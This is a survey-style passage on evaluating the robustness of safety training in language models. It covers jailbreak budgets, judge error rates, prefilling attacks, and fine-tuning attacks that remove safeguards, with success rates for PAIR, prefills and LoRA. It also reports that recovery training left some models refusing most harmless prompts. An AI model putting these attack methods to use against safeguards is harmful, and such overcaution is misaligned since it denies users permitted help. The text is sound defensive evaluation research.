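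Measuring attacks by a compute budget can be misleading when models differ in size, because a larger model takes more computing to run whether or not it is safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that breaking a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a weight-based attack took 20 times as much computing as breaking a half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes up to 15 times as much computing, which probably explains much of the difference. A dose-response study avoids this problem because all its models are the same size.

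Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came close to the dose-response study we need for safety training. They repeatedly attacked models and trained them on the resulting attacks, a method called adversarial training. The models were mostly classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. After different amounts of training, the researchers measured how much computation an attacker needed to fool the model on 2% of examples.

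This measure fixes the success rate and finds the budget needed to reach it, whereas the usual one fixes the budget and reports the success rate. A success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, but the budget is limited only by the researchers' resources. On the spam task, more training always increased the compute the attacker needed, though for every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the attack compute.

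There is little reason to expect the same curve from ordinary safety training, because these models trained on the same kind of attack that was later used to test them. The protection carried over to a weaker attack, but none of the models reliably resisted when the attack text came at the start of the prompt instead of the end. The design is still worth copying because it can reveal improvement long after a direct refusal test has reached its ceiling.

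Expert hours are closer to what a real attacker has to spend, since the hard part is often finding an idea. While building Llama 2-Chat, Meta counted how many prompts each tester found per hour that made the model break its rules. For the 7B model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining, so the average time per successful prompt rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find an attack that bypassed the first model's safeguards against biological misuse across many requests, and more than seven hours to find one for the second.

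Both improvements are large, but neither can be attributed to safety training alone. Meta's testers were gaining experience while the model changed, and a finished product may have filters as well as a trained model. Human search times also vary a lot. If each of the institute's figures comes from a single search, and search times follow the exponential distribution often used for waiting times, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. Comparing several doses with expert attackers would require many searches per dose, in shuffled order so that the last model doesn't face the most practised attackers.

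### When the judge has a thousand chances to be wrong

A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags a share *e* of safe replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − e)^N, the same formula as for real success. A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would make a perfectly safe model look exactly like model A, with 63% of requests apparently broken after 1,000 attempts. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the model would reach that figure after 100 attempts. To keep false successes below 5% at 1,000 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one safe reply in 20,000.

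Missed successes distort the results less than false positives do. A judge that catches only half of the successes makes each attempt look half as effective, so the attack seems to need about twice as many attempts. This shifts the curve without adding successes that never happened.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* drew 100 replies to each unchanged request. Keyword matching counted every request as broken, while a stricter judge counted half. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusted several attacks' success rates for the share of the judge's detections that were real. In one case, the adjustment moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least.

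The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. With 100 attempts and a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm on a safe request is 63%, but the chance of at least three is 8%. This works less well if the judge keeps misclassifying the same kind of reply, because the false alarms then come in groups. Having people check every flagged reply is safer, but for 100 requests with 1,000 attempts each, a 1% false alarm rate would mean reading about 1,000 false alarms.

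Researchers also need to measure the judge's error rates on the replies they intend to score. On a set of replies labelled by people, the judge in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would flag at least that share of all replies, even if the models were perfectly safe. This judge flagged 18.65% of replies under attack and 11.08% without. The labelled replies were evidently harder to judge than typical ones, so researchers can't use those error rates to correct the final scores.

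An adaptive attack that searches for whatever the judge will count as a success may fool the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Too large a budget and too weak an attacker

With a large enough budget, attacks break every model that has any chance of failing. This creates a second ceiling, at the failing end of the scale. Suppose model A has p = 0.001 for every request, and another model is ten times as hard to break, with p = 0.0001. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates are 63% and 9.5%. After 100,000, they are 100% and 99.995%, so the two models look the same, as they would on a direct refusal test. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke more than 95% of the time may also differ tenfold in the effort needed to break them.

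Researchers should report attack success at several budgets, including at least one that gives an intermediate result for each model. In some experiments, Howe and colleagues adjusted the strength of their attacks to the task so that success rates didn't stay at 0% or 100%. A dose-response study has to use the same budgets for every dose, so researchers should run a small trial beforehand to choose budgets that cover a wide range.

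A weak attacker causes the opposite error, because an attack that hardly ever works makes every model look strong. A success curve that flattens at a low level doesn't prove that a model is strong either. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a small Qwen model and used them against a larger one from a newer generation. Success rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%, and they concluded that the limit came partly from the quality of the attack. A better attack on the same model might have succeeded much more often.

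Testing the attack on a model with no safety training is a minimal check, because such a model often complies without any attack. Using several attackers that work in different ways is more informative. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training, and each attack gave a different result.

| Attack, up to ten steps | Success against Qwen3-4B | Success after extra safety training |
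|---|---|---|
| Known templates | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request | 98% | 75% |
| Search using the model's weights | 36% | 67% |

The extra training appeared to make the model considerably harder to break when tested with PAIR, but appeared to nearly double the risk when tested with the weight-based search. The training had used natural-language attacks, which may explain why it helped most against PAIR. Even against PAIR, the model with extra training was easier to break at low budgets and became harder to break only at higher ones.

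The attacker must also put equal effort into adapting to each model. Reusing an attack developed against the model at one dose biases the comparison in the same way as choosing hard prompts from one model's failures. Researchers should repeat the whole search at each dose, with the same budget and stopping rules.

### Effort to first success

A success rate at a fixed budget leaves out how quickly the attacker succeeded on each request. Recording the number of attempts, or hours, until the first success keeps that information. Statisticians call this time-to-event data, and medical researchers use the same kind of data to study how long patients survive after treatment.

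The model still refuses some requests when the budget runs out. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the number of attempts needed is unknown except that it exceeds the budget. Leaving them out badly distorts the results. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, the successful requests would take an average of about 420 attempts on model A and 10 on model B. Judged by successes alone, model B looks about 40 times as easy to break, even though it refused 99% of its requests on all 1,000 attempts.

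The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to include censored requests. At each attempt number where an attack succeeds, the researcher calculates the share of requests still being attacked that survived that attempt, then multiplies these shares together. If every request gets the same budget, the result at each point is 100% minus the attack success rate. The method becomes useful when some runs stop early, perhaps because a server failed or the money ran out.

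Suppose researchers attack 100 requests and break 20 within 50 attempts. They then have to abandon 40 of the other 80, and they break 10 of the remaining 40 by attempt 100. The success rate is 30% if the abandoned requests count as unbroken and 50% if they are excluded. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the 80% that survived the first stage by the 75% that survived the second, which gives 60% survival and a 40% success rate. This estimate is right only if the researchers' reasons for stopping were unrelated to how vulnerable the requests were. If they abandoned the requests that seemed hardest to break, the estimate would be too high.

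Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the compute needed for 50% success as infinite when an attack didn't reach that rate within ten steps. One model reached 42% under PAIR and got an infinite score, while another reached 52% under the weight-based search and got a finite one. Reporting the compute needed as "more than the amount used" would be more accurate, and would let later researchers combine the result with longer runs.

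*Escaping Alignment* handles unbroken requests this way when fitting its curves. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival analysis to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It records how many attack strategies fail against an agent before one succeeds, then estimates the hazard, the probability that the next strategy succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. To compare languages, it uses a Cox model, in which each language multiplies the hazard by a constant, and compares results only within the same harmful goal so that easy and hard goals aren't mixed.

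A dose-response study could use the same statistical model, replacing language with the amount of safety training. A hazard ratio of 0.5 between two doses would mean that, at every attempt, a request that hasn't yet succeeded is half as likely to succeed with the larger dose. Unlike the formula for independent attempts, this model also works for attackers who learn from their failures.

The assumption of a constant ratio would fail in a case like Qwen3-4B under PAIR, where extra safety training made the model weaker at low budgets and stronger at high ones. A single ratio would average the two effects and might show no difference. Researchers should first plot the survival curve for each dose and, if the curves cross, report results separately for small and large budgets.

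## What does a prefilling depth curve show?

A prefilling depth curve shows how well a model recovers after researchers write the beginning of a harmful answer for it. Models that refuse every direct harmful request can still respond very differently to such a beginning.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers begin with a set of harmful requests and a full harmful answer to each, usually from a model that has lost its safeguards. They start the tested model's reply with the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer and let the model continue. A judge decides whether the continuation is harmful. Researchers repeat this for several values of *k*, with the same requests and judge, to produce the curve.

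At k = 0 the model gets no prefilled text, so the first point on the curve is the result of the direct refusal test. Some researchers plot refusals rather than harmful continuations, which makes the curve fall instead of rise. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a continuation can be harmless without being a refusal.

### Why a model can refuse at the start and comply later

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the probability of the answer's first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose a model without safety training writes the first token of a harmful answer half the time and, once it has, finishes the answer 90% of the time, so it gives the full answer 45% of the time. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the full answer 0.09% of the time, which looks like a 500-fold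 improvement. But someone who supplies the first token still gets the rest 90% of the time.

Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, one token at a time. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to their 330 instructions. At each position in an answer, both models received the request and the harmful text so far, and each assigned a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

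D = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where *p* is a token's probability under the safety-trained model and *q* its probability under the pretrained one. Imagine a vocabulary of only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that continues the harmful answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token 99% and the pretrained model gives it 1%, the divergence is about 4.5. If both give it the same probability, the divergence is zero.

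For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Deep inside a harmful answer, the safety-trained models predicted nearly the same next words as models with no safety training. Consistent with this, the share of harmful continuations in the prefilling tests rose quickly from near zero to more than 50% as *k* grew.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why training would work this way. Once a refusal is under way, even a pretrained model can predict how it continues, so it learns little from the later words of a training example. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the push to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 5% gets 19 times the push of a token at 95%. Lyu and colleagues prove that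 if the later tokens are almost certain, training changes mainly the early ones. In the two pretrained models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that level the later tokens still get a substantial push, so the theorem explains why training tends to favour early tokens but doesn't show that later ones can't change.

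### Training a model to recover

If ordinary safety examples never include an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after part of the harmful answer. Half the time the harmful part was empty, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with the answers it gave before this training.

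| Prefilled tokens | Harmful continuations, original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the pretrained model also became much larger over the later tokens. General usefulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

A direct refusal test would have missed nearly all of this, because the original model already gave no harmful answers to the 330 plain requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of recovery training to five models and also found little change on direct requests, with harmful answers going from 1–2.5% to 0–2%. But three of the five models answered far fewer harmless prompts after the training, falling from 72–98% of a sample from XSTest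 to 26–40%. The other two showed no such loss, so recovery training doesn't have to make a model overcautious, but anyone who uses it should check.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later tested much longer prefills. It took harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, prefilled up to 2,500 of them, and checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. Models that refused almost every plain AdvBench request refused fewer than 10% after 25 prefilled tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, kept refusing after longer prefills, but refused fewer than a quarter of requests after 100 tokens.

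Recovery-trained models also refused less often as the prefilled beginning grew longer, and at 500 tokens they refused only about 40% of the time. The version based on Google's Gemma-2-9B did somewhat better, refusing 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, while the original Gemma refused at most 1.3%. The training therefore helped well beyond Qi and colleagues' 100-token limit, though less than at shorter lengths. A curve that stops at 40 tokens would show an almost complete repair, so a study should extend the curve past the longest beginning that the models saw in training.

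Zhang and colleagues' own remedy doesn't change the model's weights. It periodically inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and examines the model's internal activity at that point. A simple classifier trained on this activity distinguished harmful conversations from benign ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, and stopping the answer whenever the classifier detected harm kept refusals near 100% at every length up to 2,500 tokens. So a model can continue a text even when its internal activity clearly marks the text as harmful. The depth curve measures only what the model writes, so a low refusal rate at 500 tokens doesn't mean the model can no longer detect that the text is harmful.

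### Deeper refusals without recovery examples

Coalson and Hong tried to make refusals harder to switch off without training on prefilled answers. Earlier research had found that refusal in many models depends heavily on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that removing this direction makes the model comply. Their method finds the direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats this with the new direction, up to ten times, so the model ends up with several independent ways to refuse.

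The prefills were short, agreeable openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Averaged over five models and all prefill lengths, attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely between models. Attack success stayed at or below 5.5% on three of the models and ranged from 83.5% to 87.5% on Llama3-8B. Without Llama3-8B, the 21.7% average would be about 6%.

The method's best result against six prompt-only attacks was on Llama3-8B, where the attacks had an average success rate of 0.5%. But the same model recovered very poorly from a harmful start. Testing only its resistance to persuasion would have made it seem the most robust of the five models.

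The same training can also deepen safety much more in one model than in another. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write down a decision to comply or refuse before replying. To see how much protection remained after that decision, they forced the model to write "refuse" and then prefilled the first *k* tokens of a harmful reply. Without the training, both models lost most of their safety within a few tokens, and their curves then stayed flat. The trained Llama stayed mostly safe after short prefills, and its safety declined gradually as *k* grew. The trained Qwen3 gained little, and at larger *k* its curve met the untrained model's.

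These curves can't go on the same axes as Qi and colleagues' because the first point isn't a direct refusal test. At k = 0, the model is already in the middle of a conversation designed to trick it and has committed to refusing. The probe also used only 104 conversations, so the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way. The contrast between the two models is still informative, because testing only Llama would have made the method look much deeper than it is on Qwen3. Ma and colleagues didn't claim that the defence protects against prefilling, since they designed it for attackers who control only the user's messages.

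### Reducing a curve to a number

A dose-response study with six doses produces six curves, and a summary makes them easier to compare. For example, two hypothetical models might both give harmful answers to 1% of plain requests.

| Prefilled tokens | Model X, harmful | Model Y, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 15% |
| 20 | 70% | 45% |
| 40 | 75% | 85% |

The models score the same on the direct refusal test. With five tokens prefilled, about 20 requests per model would be enough to tell them apart, according to the earlier formula for comparing failure rates.

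One summary of the curve is the number of prefilled tokens at which half the continuations are harmful. Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives 7.5 tokens for model X and 22.5 for model Y, so Y withstands a prefill three times as long. This number is easy to explain, but some curves never reach 50%. By the same method, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 50% at about 9 tokens, while the recovery-trained version had reached only 4.5% by 40 tokens, where the measurements stopped. Its result should be recorded as "more than 40" and treated as censored, like a request for which every attempt in a budgeted attack fails.

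The area under the curve uses all the points. Dividing it by the range of *k* gives the average harmful share over that range, which is 61% for model X and 42% for model Y. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this average fell from about 50% to about 3% with recovery training. However, the average depends on the largest *k* the researchers test. If both invented curves stayed flat after 40 tokens, the averages up to 200 tokens would be 72% for X and 76% for Y, and the ranking would reverse. Researchers should therefore fix the range before they see the results.

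The slope shows where protection weakens fastest. Model X loses 7.8 percentage points per token over the first five tokens and only 0.25 between 20 and 40, while Model Y loses 0.8 per token over the first range and 2 over the second. Shallow safety training should produce a steep start followed by a plateau. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat closely matches this pattern, with a rise of about 8 points per token up to five tokens and almost none after 20.

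None of the three summaries shows by itself that the curves of X and Y cross, so a study should also print the curves. It should calculate margins of error by resampling whole requests, because the points on a curve come from the same requests. A request that fails at 10 tokens will probably fail at 20, so five points on 100 requests provide much less information than 500 independent tests.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

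Token-by-token comparisons like Qi and colleagues' are sometimes used on their own to measure depth. They need no judge and give a result for every position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes after safety training, on a logarithmic scale. Presenting the training examples in a planned order raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. If those are natural logarithms, safety training made a typical unsafe token about 8,000 times less likely with the planned order, compared with about 27 times without it. Resistance to prefilling improved too. Because the order of the examples can affect depth, a dose-response study shouldn't let it vary along with their number.

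The general divergence is harder to interpret because it registers any difference between two models, including differences unrelated to safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a high divergence through both the reasoning and the final answer of a safety-trained reasoning model. The divergence stayed very low on ordinary tasks, which strengthens the case that it reflects safety training. Ma and colleagues found a case where the measure would have been misleading. Telling an untrained model to write its decision first made its predictions diverge from the original's throughout the answer, even though its weights were unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly accepts depth probes as evidence consistent with shallow safety training in certain models, but not as proof that training changes only a model's style. If the two kinds of measure disagree, the prefilling curve should carry more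 weight because it records what the model does.

### Whose harmful text

The curve depends on which text the researchers prefill. Prefilling ten tokens that merely agree to help is a different test from prefilling ten tokens of a detailed answer. The studies above used both kinds, so their percentages at a given *k* aren't comparable.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) show how much the text matters in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 kinds of beginning, with five versions of each, on a wide range of open models. For most of six large recent models, the most effective kind alone succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. When they counted a request as broken if any of the 23 kinds worked, success approached 100% for nearly all the models. A curve based on one answer per request therefore doesn't show what an attacker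 with a choice of beginnings could achieve.

Counting a success whenever any of many tries produces a harmful answer also adds the effect of repeated sampling, which has nothing to do with depth. Struppek and colleagues controlled for this by sending each request 115 times without prefilled text. An updated DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of requests, so most of the apparent effect of prefilling on that model would have appeared without it.

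A model may also react to signs that it didn't write the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with harmless preferences, such as which kind of video game a model favours. The researchers inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and then asked the model whether the words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual choice.

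If the same happens with harmful text, a model might recover because the prefilled beginning is unlike its own writing, and do worse when the same content is in its own style. More safety training could also change a model's style, so the prefilled text might match the model's style better at one dose than at another. The answers used for prefilling should at least come from a model outside the study, for the same reason that hard prompts should. Testing with two sets of answers in different styles would show whether the ranking of the doses depends on style.

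### Scoring only what the model wrote

A judge who reads the whole reply, including the prefilled part, can mark a model as harmful for words that the researchers supplied. If a model always refused immediately after the prefilled text, a reply with five prefilled tokens would contain nothing useful, but one with 200 might contain half a set of instructions before the refusal. The judge would flag more replies as *k* grew, so the curve would rise even though the model always refused. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by showing their two automated judges only the request and the continuation.

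Hiding the beginning can make a continuation hard to interpret when it starts mid-sentence, and a harmful step may look innocent without the text before it. People should therefore check a sample of continuations with the beginning visible but clearly marked as not written by the model.

The scoring rule matters even for very short prefills. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) prefilled six tokens and scored the results on AdvBench in two ways. A search for refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 73.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.8% for Llama-2-7B, while a language model trained as a judge gave 22.9% and 27.1%. The newer model therefore looks far weaker than the older one under the phrase search but slightly stronger under the judge. The phrase search again counts vague or harmless replies as successful attacks.

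This also limits what we can conclude from Zhang and colleagues' figures. They searched for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that turned to something harmless, or refused only after 60 tokens, counted as failing to refuse. The fall in refusals is too large for this to explain all of it, but the share of harmful continuations may be lower than the share counted as non-refusals.

### Reasoning models and closed interfaces

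Researchers can prefill a reasoning model's chain of thought or its answer. Prefilling the chain of thought tests whether the model can correct a harmful line of reasoning. Prefilling the answer after the model has reasoned normally tests whether it acts on its own conclusion. Prefilling the answer with no reasoning removes a step that might have led the model to refuse. Each method produces a different curve, so researchers need to report which one they used.

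Reasoning seems to make models somewhat more resistant to prefilling. In Struppek and colleagues' comparison of six large models, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, though at least one kind of prefilled beginning got it to comply with 75% of requests. But beginnings tailored to particular reasoning models worked better than generic ones, so a curve that shows resistance to generic text may mean only that the text didn't resemble the way the model normally starts.

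Some companies don't let users prefill a model's answer or its reasoning. For closed models that don't accept prefilled reasoning, Wang and colleagues put imitation reasoning in the visible reply instead, which isn't quite the same test. Outsiders can't measure a proper curve for a model without prefill access, and ordinary users can't attack it by prefilling. The company can still measure the curve, and the result would matter if the weights were ever stolen or released. Dose-response studies rarely have this problem, because the researchers train the models themselves.

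### Training on the test

Recovery training teaches a model almost exactly what the curve measures, so a better curve might reflect practice at this one task. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a variant of prefilling in which the harmful text appears partway through a refusal instead of at the start. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples that began with 50 harmful tokens, and compared it with a version trained on the same requests with ordinary refusals.

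| Training | Harmful text at the start (25 to 100 tokens) | Harmful text partway through (25 to 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% to 84.3% | 76.6% to 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% to 20.9% | 18.4% to 34.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 6.5% to 21.2% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

They conclude that recovery training transfers poorly and that safety training needs more than depth. That seems too harsh. The recovery-trained model did worse when the harmful text moved, but it still failed far less often than the model trained on ordinary refusals. The practice effect accounts for part of the gain.

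Attacks that work through the prompt are a stricter check. Recovery training greatly improved Gemma-2-9B's depth curve, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack that disguises requests in elaborate wording succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model, compared with 92% against the original. In Coalson and Hong's experiments, recovery training lowered the average success rate of six prompt attacks on the same model only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

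Elsewhere the training helped much more. For Coalson and Hong's other four models, average attack success fell from 10.9–40.9% to 2.2–9.0%, although three of them had begun to refuse most harmless XSTest prompts. Attacks that added optimised text to the request also worked less often on Qi and colleagues' model. Their success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on Qi and colleagues' own instructions and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench.

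The best evidence that recovery training has a general benefit comes from Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. They trained the pretrained Llama 3 70B to switch to a refusal from every position in a harmful answer, and compared it with a version trained on the same number of ordinary safety examples. Six attacks, most of which had little in common with prefilling, succeeded 8.8% of the time on average against the recovery-trained model and 70.6% against the other. Average scores on tests of helpfulness were nearly the same (81.4 against 81.9). Recovery training can therefore build resistance to other attacks, but whether it does depends on the model, so an improved prefilling curve isn't enough to show that it has.

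The curve is useful even if it doesn't predict other attacks. It tests the claim that safety training acts mainly on the opening words, and it measures how a model responds to prefilling, which anyone with an open model can do. The objection applies when someone presents the curve as a general measure of safety, or when one dose contains recovery examples and another doesn't. A study of ordinary safety data can leave such examples out of every dose, so that no model is trained for the test.

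In that setting, if additional refusals only reinforce the opening, the first point of the curve will reach its ceiling while the rest hardly moves. If they act more deeply, the whole curve will shift. The little evidence so far favours the first outcome. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on ordinary refusals when it already had plenty of safety training. When harmful text appeared partway through, it still failed at least three quarters of the time, much as the original model did. Xue and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B with a related model that had no safety training, and found that safety training gave no protection as the number of prefilled tokens grew. Neither experiment varied the amount of safety training in steps, and the second compared models from different developers, so both could have missed a small or gradual deepening.

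## How many fine-tuning steps does it take to make a model harmful?

A model with ordinary safety training can become harmful after a handful of fine-tuning steps, while some safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning have lasted for hundreds. The number of steps depends heavily on how the attacker trains the model and how much harm counts as failure, so a step count means little unless researchers report both.

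To measure how many steps it takes to make a model harmful, researchers fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using a fixed recipe. At regular intervals, they give the model a separate set of harmful requests and have a judge score its answers. Steps to threshold is the first step at which the score exceeds a harmfulness threshold set in advance. The test at step 0, before any fine-tuning, is the direct refusal test.

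Each fine-tuning step runs the model on a small batch of examples and updates its weights once. With 300 examples in batches of four, one full pass through the data, called an epoch, takes 75 steps. Unlike a jailbreak or a prefilled answer, a successful fine-tuning run changes the model permanently, so the attacker no longer needs to disguise requests.

### Strong and weak resistance

The definitions come from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. Let f(t) be the model's harm score after t steps, and φ the highest score the defender will accept. A model has strong resistance if f(t) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains. It has weak resistance if it crosses φ only after some minimum number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. Steps to threshold measures weak resistance:

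steps to threshold = the smallest t for which f(t) > φ

No experiment can show strong resistance, because every run has to end. A run that ends below the harmfulness threshold is censored, meaning we know only that the model didn't reach the threshold in that many steps. Rosati and colleagues think that showing strong resistance would take a theoretical proof.

They suggest two ways to set the threshold. The strict threshold is the safety-trained model's harm score before any attack. The looser one requires only that the protected model end up less harmful than an unprotected model after the same attack, and they don't consider meeting it a real defence.

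In a small demonstration, they used the strict version. They set the threshold at 1.22, the average harm score of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then gave the model a simple form of protection and fine-tuned it on 300 harmful examples. After 75 steps, its answers again averaged 1.22.

Rosati and colleagues declined to call this even weak resistance. The run was too short to find the step where the protection would fail, and a real attacker could try other settings. Higher learning rates, which make each step change the weights more, did produce harmful behaviour.

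The strict threshold also doesn't allow for chance variation. The test set had 80 questions, and with scores from 1 to 5, an average of 1.22 has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.10. An unchanged model tested again would therefore score above 1.22 about half the time. A usable threshold has to be clearly higher than the score at step 0.

### How the threshold can change the ranking

Suppose researchers train three copies of a model on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 safety examples. They fine-tune each copy on the same harmful data and test it every 10 steps. These invented figures show the share of harmful answers.

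| Fine-tuning steps | 500 safety examples | 2,000 safety examples | 8,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| 30 | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| 40 | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| 50 | 72% | 55% | 42% |
| 60 | 78% | 70% | 56% |

With a threshold of 10%, the counts are 30, 10 and 20 steps, from the smallest dose to the largest, so the model with the smallest dose appears most resistant. With a threshold of 50%, the counts are 40, 50 and 60, and resistance rises with dose. The order changes because the model with 500 examples reaches 10% last but needs only 10 more steps to reach 50%, while the other two need 40 more.

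Both rankings are correct. A low threshold shows when the damage starts, which matters if even a few harmful answers are too many, while a high one shows when the safeguard has mostly gone. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the curves can pick whichever ranking they prefer, so they should set at least two thresholds beforehand and publish the curves.

### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

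Most of the long step counts in the literature come from attempts to protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a method called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack and adjusts the model so that the attack fails. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default.

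They mainly measured dangerous knowledge, not refusal. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for expert knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Random guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% and the TAR version 28.1%. After the attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, while models protected by four other methods were back up to between 61% and 66%.

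TAR produced a smaller gain in a separate test of refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary safety-trained model. The large improvement in resistance therefore applies to dangerous knowledge and is little evidence of how long a refusal lasts.

These results are scores at a fixed attack budget, not counts of the steps needed to reach a threshold, but one experiment tracked the attacks step by step. The attack recovered the dangerous knowledge in under 20 steps from a model protected by an older method, but had made little progress after 1,000 steps against a model protected by TAR. Simulating longer attacks during training also made the protection last longer. TAR's training is very close to the test used to evaluate it, as recovery training is to the test behind the prefilling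 curves.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of the 1,000-step attacks five times each, shuffling the training data differently every time. Originally, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and traced it to a software bug that had limited their test attacks to data orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed the bug, protection still held consistently for 500 steps against nearly all the attacks, but not for 1,000.

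Qi, Wei and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. An early version of the TAR results covered 28 attacks, of which only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but two attacks had little effect on the average. A step count can be distorted in the same way. If 26 attacks needed 1,000 steps and two needed 50, the average would be 932, but an attacker who knew the faster method would need only 50.

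Training a model to resist fine-tuning on dangerous knowledge can weaken its refusals. Before any attack, the second released version of TAR complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 4.3% for the original model. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also largely restored the biosecurity scores, so TAR had not erased the knowledge it was meant to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. A step count for such a model measures how long it takes to teach it something new. The researchers fine-tuned for as many as 10,000 steps, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

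Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold harmful knowledge without removing it, so an attacker only has to undo the withholding. Rosati and colleagues list earlier attacks that removed GPT-4's safeguards with as few as 15 harmful examples. Researchers who vary ordinary safety data should therefore expect attacks to need tens of examples rather than thousands.

### Why some models take more steps than others

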